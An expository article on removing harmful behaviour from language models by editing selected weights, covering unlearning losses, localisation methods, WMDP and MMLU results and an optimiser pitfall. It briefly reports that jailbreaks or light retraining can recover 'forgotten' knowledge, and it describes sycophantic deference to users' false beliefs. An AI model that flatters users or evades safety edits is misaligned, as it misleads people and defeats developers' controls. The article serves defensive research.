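# Editing Selected Model Weights with Custom Loss Functions to Remove Harmful Behaviour

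## What it means to edit selected weights

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text using a long list of numbers, its weights, which are adjusted during training. Training can also produce unwelcome behaviour, such as giving competent help with a cyberattack or agreeing with whatever the user believes. A developer who finds such behaviour in a finished model can change some of the weights. The developer picks out the weights that seem to carry the behaviour and writes a loss function, a score that training lowers, which penalises both the behaviour and changes to the model's other behaviour. Only the chosen weights are then trained further. These edits tend to go wrong in two ways. Many abilities depend on the same weights, so an edit can damage abilities it was not meant to change. An edit can also stop a model from showing a behaviour while leaving the means to produce it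 in place.

### The parts of a language model

A model uses the same weights for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it answers a particular prompt, so they vary from prompt to prompt. An edit changes the weights, which in turn changes the activations.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, names the transformer as the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It holds perhaps a few hundred numbers per token in a small model and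 tens of thousands in a large one. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step that one layer performs as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here *h* is the residual stream at token *i* after layer *l*, *a* is the attention heads' contribution, and *m* is the MLP's. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so that output stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

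An attention head moves information between tokens by reading from one token's stream and writing to another's. Each layer has many heads working in parallel. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) comes after the heads and works on each token's stream separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into the same token's stream, and an MLP layer then combines them into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

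Much of the editing literature works on MLPs, so their construction matters. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) gives the form common in recent models:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{down}^{\top}\big(\sigma(W_{gate}\,x) \odot W_{up}\,x\big)$$

The layer multiplies its input *x* by two matrices of weights, passes one of the results through a nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the two results entry by entry. A third matrix brings the product back to the size of the stream. A neuron usually means one entry of the product before the third matrix resizes it. Elhage and colleagues estimate that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron has its own slice of all three matrices. Two slices determine how strongly it responds to the stream, and the third determines what it adds back. An editor can therefore change one neuron's weights without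 changing those of other neurons. Papers sometimes use "neuron" more loosely, to mean a single dimension of any activation.

### Loss and gradient

The usual loss for a language model is cross-entropy. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Training averages this loss over a large amount of text.

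The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises when that weight rises slightly. A training step moves every weight a little way against its entry:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

where θ stands for all the weights and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Nothing in this procedure requires the loss to be cross-entropy on ordinary text. Any score that varies smoothly with the weights will do, which is why an editor can write one for the purpose.

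### The general problem

Editing selected weights then comes down to one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{remove}(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, L_{preserve}(\theta; D_r, \theta_0) \quad \text{with } \theta_i = \theta_{0,i} \text{ wherever } m_i = 0$$

The removal term reduces the unwanted behaviour, the preservation term penalises change in everything else, and λ sets the weight of preservation relative to removal. If λ is zero, nothing protects the rest of the model, and if it is very large, the model barely changes and the behaviour survives. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-term sum of this kind as a common formulation, but notes that it may not be the only one or the best. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) still starts from this formulation, and sorts existing methods along two independent axes, the objective they optimise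 and the scope of the intervention. In the formula here, the two terms make up the objective and the condition on the right defines the scope.

*D_f* is the forget set, the examples that show the behaviour or knowledge to remove. These need not come from the model's training data. Liu and colleagues mention collections of harmful prompts and responses, passages extracted from the model, and synthetic text written around a concept. *D_r* is the retain set, examples of what the model must still do after the edit. θ₀ denotes the weights before the edit, and the frozen copy is a model that keeps those weights throughout training.

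The frozen copy is there for comparison, and the comparison usually takes the form of a KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For two probability distributions *p* and *q* over the next token *v*,

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The KL divergence between the frozen copy and the edited model is zero when their predictions agree exactly and grows as they differ. Suppose the frozen copy gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.9 as the next word and the edited model gives it 0.6. If we treat every other continuation as a single outcome, the divergence of the frozen copy from the edited model is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The order matters, because swapping the two models gives about 0.31. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists KL divergence on the retain set as one of two standard preservation terms. The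 other is ordinary prediction loss on the same examples, which needs no frozen copy.

The mask *m* holds a one for each weight that may change and a zero for each weight that may not. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, apply theirs in the most direct way, by multiplying it into the gradient at every step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(m \odot \nabla L(\theta))$$

A weight with a zero in the mask gets a gradient of zero, so training leaves it fixed. Some optimisers also shrink every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient, and an implementation has to switch that off for the fixed weights. Their mask allows changes to about 3% of what they count as MLP neurons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) makes a much coarser selection and updates three consecutive layers. Finding the right weights is a separate research problem, known as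 localisation.

The terms in the loss vary just as widely. Li and colleagues compare the edited model's activations with those of the frozen copy, and neither term uses next-word predictions. O'Brien and colleagues use cross-entropy on better answers, plus a KL term and a term for the entropy (the spread) of a distribution. In *EvoMU* (2026), a language model proposes candidate loss functions as short pieces of code. Each function takes the log-probabilities that the edited model assigns to the forget and retain examples, optionally with those of a reference model, and returns one number.

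### Facts, bodies of knowledge and dispositions

The smallest target for an edit is a single fact. Given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", GPT models reliably continue with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues change weights in one MLP layer so that the continuation becomes "Paris". This kind of edit has one definite new answer, and anyone can check it by paraphrasing the prompt and asking about a few other landmarks.

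Knowledge of how to carry out a cyberattack has no such boundaries. Nobody can list every item in it, so the forget set is only a sample, and the edit has to affect knowledge outside that sample. Li and colleagues kept their test questions out of training for this reason. The edited model also doesn't have to give any particular answer, since either a refusal or a novice's guess would be acceptable. Liu and colleagues point out that fact editing starts from a known new response, while in unlearning the right response is sometimes unknown.

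Sycophancy, which O'Brien and colleagues define as unwarranted deference to user preferences, is a disposition. They cite a measurement in which models responded sycophantically in 58.19% of cases and agreed their way to a wrong answer in 14.66%. A model that confirms a user's mistaken belief may well answer correctly when the user states no belief, so the cause need not be a lack of knowledge. The goal is to change how the model responds to the same prompts, so O'Brien and colleagues' training data pair prompts that contain a false belief with answers that do not defer to it. Toxic language is similar. A loss that only makes the model's answers worse may be acceptable for attack techniques, where a useless answer is a success, but applied to sycophancy it would make the assistant incompetent as well as less flattering.

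### Retraining, steering and filtering

The cleanest way to remove the influence of some data is to retrain the model from scratch without them. Liu and colleagues call this the gold standard but note that it requires the entire training set and a very large amount of computing. For a disposition such as sycophancy, the main obstacle is that no particular set of documents accounts for it. O'Brien and colleagues trace sycophancy largely to training on human preferences, which can reward agreement over accuracy. A less demanding option is fine-tuning, or further training, of the whole model on a small set of examples. This uses the same method as a masked edit but allows every weight to change, and O'Brien and colleagues argue that it can introduce new faults unrelated to the old one.

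Steering changes the model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. In Contrastive Activation Addition, a developer computes a vector associated with a behaviour and adds it to the residual stream during generation. This needs no training run, but it must be repeated every time the model is used, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that it can make the output less fluent.

Prompts and filters act on the text that enters or leaves the model. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which such guardrails matched the results of fine-tuning, but they object that the underlying model has unlearned nothing, and that jailbreaks (prompts built to get around safeguards) may still extract the information it holds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also run the model without the filter or the steering vector, whereas an edit to the weights is part of every copy of the edited model. That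 advantage depends on how well the edit removes the harmful behaviour. Liu and colleagues also report several studies in which attackers recovered supposedly forgotten information from edited models, through jailbreaks or a little further training.

Security knowledge is useful to defenders as well as attackers, so Li and colleagues suggest that a provider could offer the edited model to the general public and the unedited one to approved users such as security professionals.

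### Where the method comes from

The removal term comes from machine unlearning, which began as a response to data-protection rules such as the "right to be forgotten". Deleting a person's record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* credits Cao and Yang (2015) with the aim of making a model behave as though it had never been trained on the deleted data. Early work dealt mostly with classifiers and individual records. With language models, the aim widened from removing data to removing whole capabilities.

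The preservation term resembles a method from continual learning, where a network that learns task B tends to lose task A. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, added to the loss for B a penalty of (λ/2) *F_i* (θ_i − θ*_{A,i})² for each weight, where θ*_A is the solution for task A and *F_i* (the Fisher information) estimates how much that weight matters to A. They compare the penalty to a spring anchoring each weight, stiffer for the more important weights, and call the method elastic weight consolidation. On handwritten digits, penalizing all weights equally left too little room to learn B, while weighting the penalty by importance let the network learn B and retain A. The idea of locating the relevant weights before editing them came from fact editing. In 2022 Meng and colleagues traced the recall of facts in GPT-2 XL to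 MLPs in the middle layers, then edited one of those MLPs, using a KL term to preserve the model's general concept of the subject.

### Two benchmarks: WMDP and MMLU

Most experiments on hazardous knowledge report two scores, only one of which should fall. That one is usually the score on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The published edition of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. An earlier edition had 4,157, so scores from the two are not strictly comparable. Each question has four options, so blind guessing gives 25%.

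The benchmark tests dangerous knowledge by proxy because a public list of truly dangerous questions would help attackers. Li and colleagues instead collected questions on precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge, and experts removed sensitive items. They argue that a low score probably means a model lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but that a high score does not prove it dangerous, because a model that can answer the questions may still be unable to assemble the steps of an attack. Scores also have little room to fall after an edit. Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, scored 42.9% on the cybersecurity questions before any edit, only about 18 points above guessing.

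MMLU is usually the score that should hold steady after an edit. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark, which has 15,908 four-option questions, 14,079 of them in the test set, across 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Untrained crowd workers scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues put expert level at roughly 89.8%, partly by educated guess. A drop after an edit is a sign that it damaged other abilities, but the pooled score can hide a large loss in one subject. Some subjects have as few as 100 test questions, and if a model got 30 more of those wrong, its overall score would fall by only about 0.2 points.

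## Choosing which weights to change

Every masked edit starts with choosing which entries of the mask to set to one. Most localisation methods score each component of the model (a layer, an attention head, a neuron or a single weight) on how much it contributes to the unwanted behaviour, and the editor then trains only the highest-scoring components. The methods compute these scores in very different ways, and researchers disagree about whether the resulting masks work any better than random masks of the same size.

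### Restoring and blocking activations

Causal tracing measures how much of a fact a single activation carries. Meng and colleagues used it to settle on MLPs in the middle layers. A researcher runs a prompt normally and stores every activation, then runs it again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model loses track of the subject. In a third run the noise stays, but the researcher copies one stored activation back into place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, write the score as

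$$\text{effect}(t,\ell) = p(o \mid \tilde{s}, r, v_{t,\ell}) - p(o \mid \tilde{s}, r)$$

Here *o* is the correct answer, *s̃* the noised subject, *r* the rest of the prompt, and *v* the stored activation at token *t* and layer *ℓ*. In their example, adding noise to "The Space Needle" cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. A large effect at some token and layer means restoring the activation there recovers much of the lost probability.

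The third run has to be repeated for every token and layer, so a ten-token prompt in a 28-layer model takes 280 runs for one fact. Researchers usually restore a window of five or ten neighbouring layers, which makes the location less precise. Each score is also for an activation, and an earlier layer may have produced the information in it. To build a mask from these scores, the editor has to assume that the weights near a high-scoring activation are the ones to change.

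Attribution patching approximates the same quantity for all components at once:

$$\text{effect of } a \approx (a_{clean} - a_{noisy}) \cdot \frac{\partial p}{\partial a}$$

The formula multiplies the difference between the two versions of an activation by the slope of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to compute every score. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) use the formula in *Mechanistic Unlearning* as a fast and acceptably accurate substitute for causal tracing. It is inaccurate when the relationship between the activation and the probability is far from linear. For example, the slope can be near zero even though replacing the activation would change the answer.

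Path patching tests a connection instead of a component. The researcher corrupts only what one component passes to another and measures the change in the model's output. This can distinguish a component that writes the answer directly from one that passes information to later components, but there are many more connections than components. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, count 158 nodes and 11,611 edges in GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers. Testing one path at a time can also miss backup routes, because if two paths carry the same information, blocking either one alone may change very little.

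### Scores from gradients

Gradient saliency scores the weights themselves. The editor computes the loss on the forget set, takes its gradient, and ranks each weight by the size of its entry:

$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial L_f}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

A weight with high saliency may matter just as much to everything else the model does. Dividing by the gradient on the retain set corrects for this:

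$$r_i = \frac{\left|\partial L_f / \partial \theta_i\right|}{\left|\partial L_r / \partial \theta_i\right| + \varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.8 on both sets, and another has 0.2 on the forget set and 0.01 on the retain set. Saliency prefers the first weight. The ratio prefers the second, by about 20 to 1. MemFlex, a published unlearning method, applies a similar idea to whole modules and trains those in which the forget and retain gradients diverge.

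Computing these scores takes only a forward and a backward pass over each set, and storage for one or two numbers per weight. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small weight changes. Also, when a model already gives a memorised answer a probability close to one, the cross-entropy gradient on that answer is close to zero, so the best-learned examples contribute least to the score. The ratio can also be high for a weight that matters to neither set, because its denominator is tiny.

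Two attribution methods are meant to capture more than the local slope. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of steps from a neutral input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the parts that produced it, working backwards layer by layer. *SIMU* (2025), an unlearning paper that surveys selectors based on gradients and neuron attribution, reports that most experiments in this line of work used models such as BERT, which fill in blanks in a text, and that transfer to models that generate text word by word remains largely unexplored.

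### Learning the mask

An editor can also train the mask. Li, Davies and Nadeau did this in 2023 to reduce toxic language in GPT-2 Small. They gave each of the 11,611 edges a number *w* between 0 and 1. At 1 the receiver gets the sender's real output, at 0 it gets a zero or an average value, and in between it gets a mixture. They left the model's weights alone and trained only these numbers, on the loss

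$$L(w; D_{train}) - \alpha\,L(w; D_{behaviour}) + \lambda(t)\,R(w)$$

The first term keeps ordinary text predictable, and the second makes toxic text unpredictable. The third is a sparsity penalty that discourages cutting many edges. Its weight λ grows during training, so the search first finds a set of cuts that works and then reduces the number of cuts. At the end, a threshold converts each edge's number into a decision to keep or cut that edge.

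The result was a set of 12 edges. Cutting them lowered the average toxicity of continuations of toxic prompts from about 0.45 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, and from 0.944 to 0.567 on the prompts that had drawn the most toxic output. Loss on ordinary web text rose only slightly, from 4.264 to 4.280. Fine-tuning all the weights on the first two terms lowered toxicity much further, to 0.009, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text that followed a toxic passage from 4.617 to 7.402, while the 12 cuts raised it only to 4.623.

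The cuts take effect while the model runs, so this is not strictly a weight edit. The same procedure works on individual weights, with one trainable number for each, but it then needs a full training run and a lot of memory. A mask learned this way can only delete parts of the model. The penalty also favours the smallest set of cuts that works on the examples supplied, so a backup route that those examples never use is likely to remain.

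O'Brien and colleagues choose neurons for sycophancy by another route, with a sparse autoencoder and a linear probe.

### Splitting a matrix into rank-one parts

All the methods so far take the model's units as given, although a behaviour need not line up with layers, neurons or single weights. Parameter decomposition looks for better units inside the weight matrices. It writes each matrix as a sum

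$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

in which every part is the product of two vectors and therefore has rank one. Such a part responds to one direction in its input, *v*, and writes one direction, *u*, to its output.

Every MLP already has one such split. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, write the layer's output as a sum over neurons, each contributing a fixed "value vector" multiplied by the strength of the neuron's response. Infinitely many other splits add up to the same matrix, so parameter decomposition trains the parts to sum to the original weights, with as few of them as possible needed to reproduce the model's output on any one prompt. An editor can then look for parts that are needed for the forget prompts but not for the retain prompts. Such a part usually contributes to every entry of the matrix, so a mask over individual weights cannot isolate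 it, and the editor has to mask the parts instead.

Splitting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix into 4,096 parts takes twice as many numbers as the matrix holds, and the training has to cover every matrix of interest. If a mechanism is spread over several matrices, this method splits it into several parts, and someone has to recognise that they belong together. The controlled comparisons of localisation below use layers, neurons, matrix rows or single weights, so they provide no evidence for or against this method.

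### Fact lookup and output tracing

Guo and colleagues make the strongest experimental case for choosing weights carefully. They argue that causal tracing and attribution patching, which they group as output tracing, are biased towards components that strongly affect the final answer. These components often extract a fact from the residual stream and convert it into the model's answer. Editing them may leave the fact in the stream, where a different prompt can reach it. Guo and colleagues therefore think it is better to edit the earlier MLPs that look up the fact and write it into the stream.

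They located the lookup stage by hand in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose steeply. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. CounterFact, a collection of miscellaneous facts, has no short list of possible answers for a classifier to choose from, so they used path patching twice instead, first to find the components that write the answer directly and then to find the MLPs that feed those components.

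The sports data cover 1,567 athletes in basketball, baseball and football. In one task the edit reassigned 16 or 64 random athletes to a wrong sport. In another it moved every athlete in one sport to golf, and a third removed the link between a sport and its athletes without supplying a new answer. The CounterFact tasks replaced 16 or 64 facts, either together or, for the 64, in four batches of 16. For editing, the loss had three parts:

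$$L = \lambda_1 L_{injection} + \lambda_2 L_{retain} + \lambda_3 L_{SFT}$$

The removal term is the injection loss, which is cross-entropy on the new false answers. The other two terms preserve existing behaviour, using cross-entropy on the remaining facts and on the Pile, a large collection of general text. For pure unlearning, Guo and colleagues replaced the injection loss with one that lowers the probability of the correct sport. They set the score thresholds so that fact lookup, output tracing and random selection all made the same number of weights trainable. Two further baselines trained more weights, either all the MLPs or the whole model.

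Their results for unlearning basketball show how misleading it can be to test a model with the training prompt. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and lower is better in the first and third columns.

| Weights opened | Forgotten facts, training prompt | Retained facts | Forgotten facts, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |
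| All MLPs | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |

After the attribution-patching edit, the model never named basketball in the format used for training, but it picked basketball 77% of the time from a list of four sports. After the fact-lookup edit, it picked basketball 11% of the time. Random guessing would give 25%, so the fact-lookup model seems to have learned to avoid the answer, which is not quite the same as not knowing it. MMLU scores varied by less than two points across the table, so the methods differ little in collateral damage.

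The table also weakens the argument for precise localisation. Training the whole model gave 19.6% on multiple choice and training all the MLPs gave 27.9%, both far closer to fact lookup than to output tracing. Much of fact lookup's advantage here comes from avoiding a bad choice of weights. The methods differ more on the editing tasks. When the edit assigned new sports to random athletes, fact lookup beat the other localisations by more than 40% at giving the new answer in multiple choice. It also beat all the other methods, including random selections, on CounterFact multiple choice. Most methods came out about equal on the task that moved a whole sport to golf.

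Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the correct answers for half of the forgotten athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, against about 20% after edits guided by fact lookup. This contrast is less decisive than it looks, because the fuller results describe editing the whole model, all MLPs, random components or random MLPs as "competitive" with fact lookup. The other tasks did not clearly distinguish the methods. Whichever method was used, the models fully relearned the information when a whole sport had been edited, and recovered no more than 7% on CounterFact.

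The hand-made procedure is also unusually well suited to the facts it was tested on. It relied on short factual prompts and a classifier that distinguished three sports, and nobody can train a three-way classifier for "knowledge useful in a cyberattack".

### Does the location matter?

Hase and colleagues had already found that locating a fact in a model does not show which layer to edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and then edited each fact at a range of layers with ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for overwriting a fact in one MLP. Edits generally worked no better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero.

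A regression supported the same conclusion. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Edits succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, so much of that 94.7% probably reflects failures at the last layer, and there was little other variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore tried other edits, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and other editing methods. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance. They attribute this to information building up in the residual stream across many layers, which allows an edit at one layer to override what other layers have written. Tracing locates a fact in one of many places that could have held it.

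Guo and colleagues accept this conclusion about output tracing but deny that it applies to localisation in general. A fair test of their reply has to rule out the possibility that the wrong weights were selected. Lee and colleagues did this by deciding in advance where the knowledge would be stored. They used two models, of seven and eight billion weights, and TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors. After training a model on the 90% of the data that it should retain, they picked a random 10% of its value vectors and taught it the remaining 10% of the data by changing only those vectors. They then ran the unlearning twice, once on the vectors they had changed to teach it this data and once on an equal number of other vectors.

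Updating the right vectors rather than the wrong ones made no measurable difference to the trade-off between forgetting and retention. Across four unlearning losses, two models and two measures of that trade-off, all p-values exceeded 0.3, and in some cases the wrong vectors did slightly better. The result held even when each MLP's output was trained directly towards that of a model that had never seen the forget set.

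They also compared three published selectors with a random choice of 10% of value vectors, and the random choice scored highest on both models. On the Llama model, the area under the curve of forgetting against retention was 0.529 for random vectors, 0.525 for WAGLE, 0.522 for a selector based on activations and 0.491 for MemFlex. The margins are small, and Lee and colleagues had to adapt WAGLE and MemFlex, which normally score units other than value vectors. The experiment with known locations is stronger evidence because it does not depend on how good any selector is.

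A later experiment seems to contradict it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) taught models with one and seven billion weights the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then checked whether unlearning methods changed the right weights. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the correct region showed more sign of change than one from outside it, so a score of 0.5 is chance. SimNPO, the best existing method at suppressing the answers, removed most of the memorised answers but scored 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model, barely above chance.

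When Boglioni and colleagues gave a very simple unlearning method the true mask, its precision rose to 0.915. The method then reproduced 1.6% of the tokens in the forgotten email addresses, compared with 17.7% for SimNPO, and leaked the fewest addresses after further training on other people's details. SimNPO did equally well at preventing leaks of phone and driver's licence numbers.

The two results conflict less than they first appear to. The true mask in LACUNA covers three of the six groups, or 15% of the eligible weights. Boglioni and colleagues did not run the same simple method on a random 15%, so the benefit could come from restricting the edit or from choosing the right location. Lee and colleagues ran that control and found no benefit from location, but they measured forgetting and retention without trying to bring the knowledge back. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric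 Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to include both the control and a recovery attempt. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, it found that existing methods change how a model retrieves knowledge more than they change the value vectors that store it, which a test of outputs alone would miss.

### When a chosen mask beats a random one

Localisation's clearest success comes from an experiment without training. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) set selected rows of weight matrices to zero so that a model would refuse more harmful requests. Each row produces one entry of a layer's output. They scored rows by how strongly they pushed the model towards compliance on harmful prompts, subtracted the corresponding score on matched harmless prompts, and lowered the scores of rows that the model needs for ordinary text. As a control, they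 tried three random masks, each of which zeroed the same number of rows in each layer as the selected set.

On Llama-3.1-8B, changing the selected rows made the model refuse a larger share of harmful prompts than changing random rows did in all five categories of harm, by between 0.46 and 0.77. For prompts about crime, the share refused was 0.926 with the selected rows and 0.264 with the random ones. For medical prompts, it was 0.768 and 0.003. The random rows were matched to the selected rows layer by layer, so the gain came from the particular rows chosen and not from their depth in the model.

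The crime and hate edits lowered scores on a school mathematics test by 22 to 34 points and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests that only look dangerous from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The medical and legal edits zeroed about a tenth of the rows and reduced accuracy on the mathematics test to zero.

Even here, two attribution methods that both installed refusal shared only 3% to 6% of their top 1% of rows (shared rows as a share of all rows that either method picked). So a selected mask can do far better than chance without being the only one that works. Eswar and colleagues also warn against the common shortcut of trusting a selector because its ranking stays the same when the sample of text changes. Ranking rows by average activation gave nearly identical results across samples (a rank correlation of 0.994), but when they zeroed the 30% of rows that this method ranked least important,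 the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose to about 140,000. Integrated gradients gave a less stable ranking but a perplexity of 98.

Zeroing a row of weights can only remove what that row already does, so the mask has to select the right row. Training can give almost any large enough set of weights a new function, including cancelling the effect of other weights. This difference would explain why location matters so much in Eswar and colleagues' results and so little in Lee and colleagues', though no experiment has varied only whether the selected weights are zeroed or trained. In the evidence so far, a chosen mask beats a random one of equal size when the edit zeroes weights, and in Guo and colleagues' tests when the forgotten fact comes up in a new format. It does not reliably do so when the selected weights are trained and the test covers only forgetting and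 retention. It has also not yet been shown to resist relearning better than a random mask.

A random control can also do badly because of how it was set up. Guo and colleagues' random components left 95% of the basketball facts intact even in the training format, whereas Lee and colleagues' random vectors worked as well as any. Guo and colleagues tuned learning rates for causal tracing, fact lookup and the whole model, but reused the causal tracing settings for random components. They also drew whole components, while Lee and colleagues drew value vectors from the entire model. Matching the random mask to the chosen one layer by layer and tuning its learning rate separately would better test whether a selector is worth using.

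### Applying the mask, and a fault in AdamW

If the mask covers whole matrices, the editor can tell the training software not to compute gradients for the others, which saves time and memory. This doesn't work for a mask that selects individual weights or neurons within a matrix, so the editor has to set the gradients of the unselected weights to zero, as O'Brien and colleagues do, before the optimiser (the routine that turns gradients into weight changes) takes its step.

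The shrinkage that some optimisers apply at every step still reaches the masked weights. In AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, it is called weight decay, and the full update is

$$\theta_i \leftarrow (1 - \eta\delta)\,\theta_i - \eta\,u_i$$

where η is the learning rate, δ the decay setting, and *u* the step that the optimiser works out from current and past gradients. For a masked weight whose gradient has always been zero, *u* is zero as well. The first factor remains. After *T* steps at a constant learning rate the weight has become

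$$\theta_i^{(T)} = (1 - \eta\delta)^T\,\theta_{0,i} \approx e^{-\eta\delta T}\,\theta_{0,i}$$

The size of the loss depends on the product of the three settings:

| Learning rate | Decay | Steps | Shrinkage of "frozen" weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.0005% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.00005 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 1.0% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 9.5% |

The effect is negligible in a short run with weak decay, but a long run with strong decay shrinks every weight that was supposed to stay fixed, perhaps 97% of the model. The preservation term cannot correct those weights directly, because the mask also blocks its gradient on them, so it can only compensate by changing the few weights that are still trainable. The same script may shrink the fixed weights in 32-bit arithmetic but leave them unchanged in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format in which a change of less than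 about 0.2% in one step is lost to rounding.

Adam, AdamW's predecessor, can move masked weights further than AdamW does. Common implementations add the weight decay to the gradient inside the optimiser, after the editor has applied the mask. Adam then rescales the result, so even a tiny decay produces a step of roughly the full learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a thousand such steps can move a masked weight by about 0.01, which is a large fraction of many weights in a language model.

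The simplest remedy is to set weight decay to zero, as Guo and colleagues did. An editor who wants decay on the open weights can leave whole frozen matrices out of the optimiser. For frozen entries inside a trained matrix, the editor can restore the original values after every step:

$$\theta \leftarrow m \odot \theta + (1 - m) \odot \theta_0$$

This also undoes any weight movement left over from past gradients, which can occur if the mask changes during training. A final comparison with the frozen copy should then show exactly zero difference wherever the mask is zero.

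## The part of the loss that removes the behaviour

The gradient of the removal term determines which way the trainable weights move and whether they converge. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares unlearning losses by their gradients. Some removal terms act on the probabilities of the words in the forget set, while others act on the activations those words produce inside the model.

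### Gradient ascent

The simplest removal term reverses ordinary training. Instead of lowering cross-entropy, the editor raises it on the forget set, which amounts to minimising

$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the edited model gives to the answer *y* after the prompt *x*, and 𝔼 is an average over the forget set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that training on these examples lowered the model's loss on them, so raising it again should roughly undo that training.

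To see why this goes wrong, we need one more detail of how a model predicts. It gives every token a score, called a logit and written *z*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_t = e^{z_t}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. For an unwanted token *t* and any other token *j*, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \ln p_t}{\partial z_t} = 1 - p_t, \qquad \frac{\partial \ln p_t}{\partial z_j} = -p_j$$

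Gradient ascent lowers the unwanted token's logit with a gradient of size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability. The gradient grows from 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 to 0.5 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.999 when *p* is 0.001, so it is largest for tokens that the model has almost stopped predicting. Ordinary training has the same factor with the opposite sign, so its updates shrink to zero as the model learns the token, and training settles down.

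The loss also has no lower bound. Cutting a token's probability from nearly 1 to 0.001 lowers the loss by 6.9. Cutting it again to 0.000001 lowers the loss by another 6.9, although a user would see no difference.

This pushing also changes weights that other text depends on, and eventually the whole model degrades. Zhang, Lin and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. They used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget some of the fictional authors in TOFU. The model's general performance soon fell to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. They measured forgetting by comparison with a model that had never seen those authors. Such a model gives plausible wrong answers rather than gibberish, so forgetting improved briefly and then got worse. When they removed 1% of the authors, forgetting peaked at the sixth training step. An editor can stop training early, but the researchers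 found no pattern that would predict when to stop.

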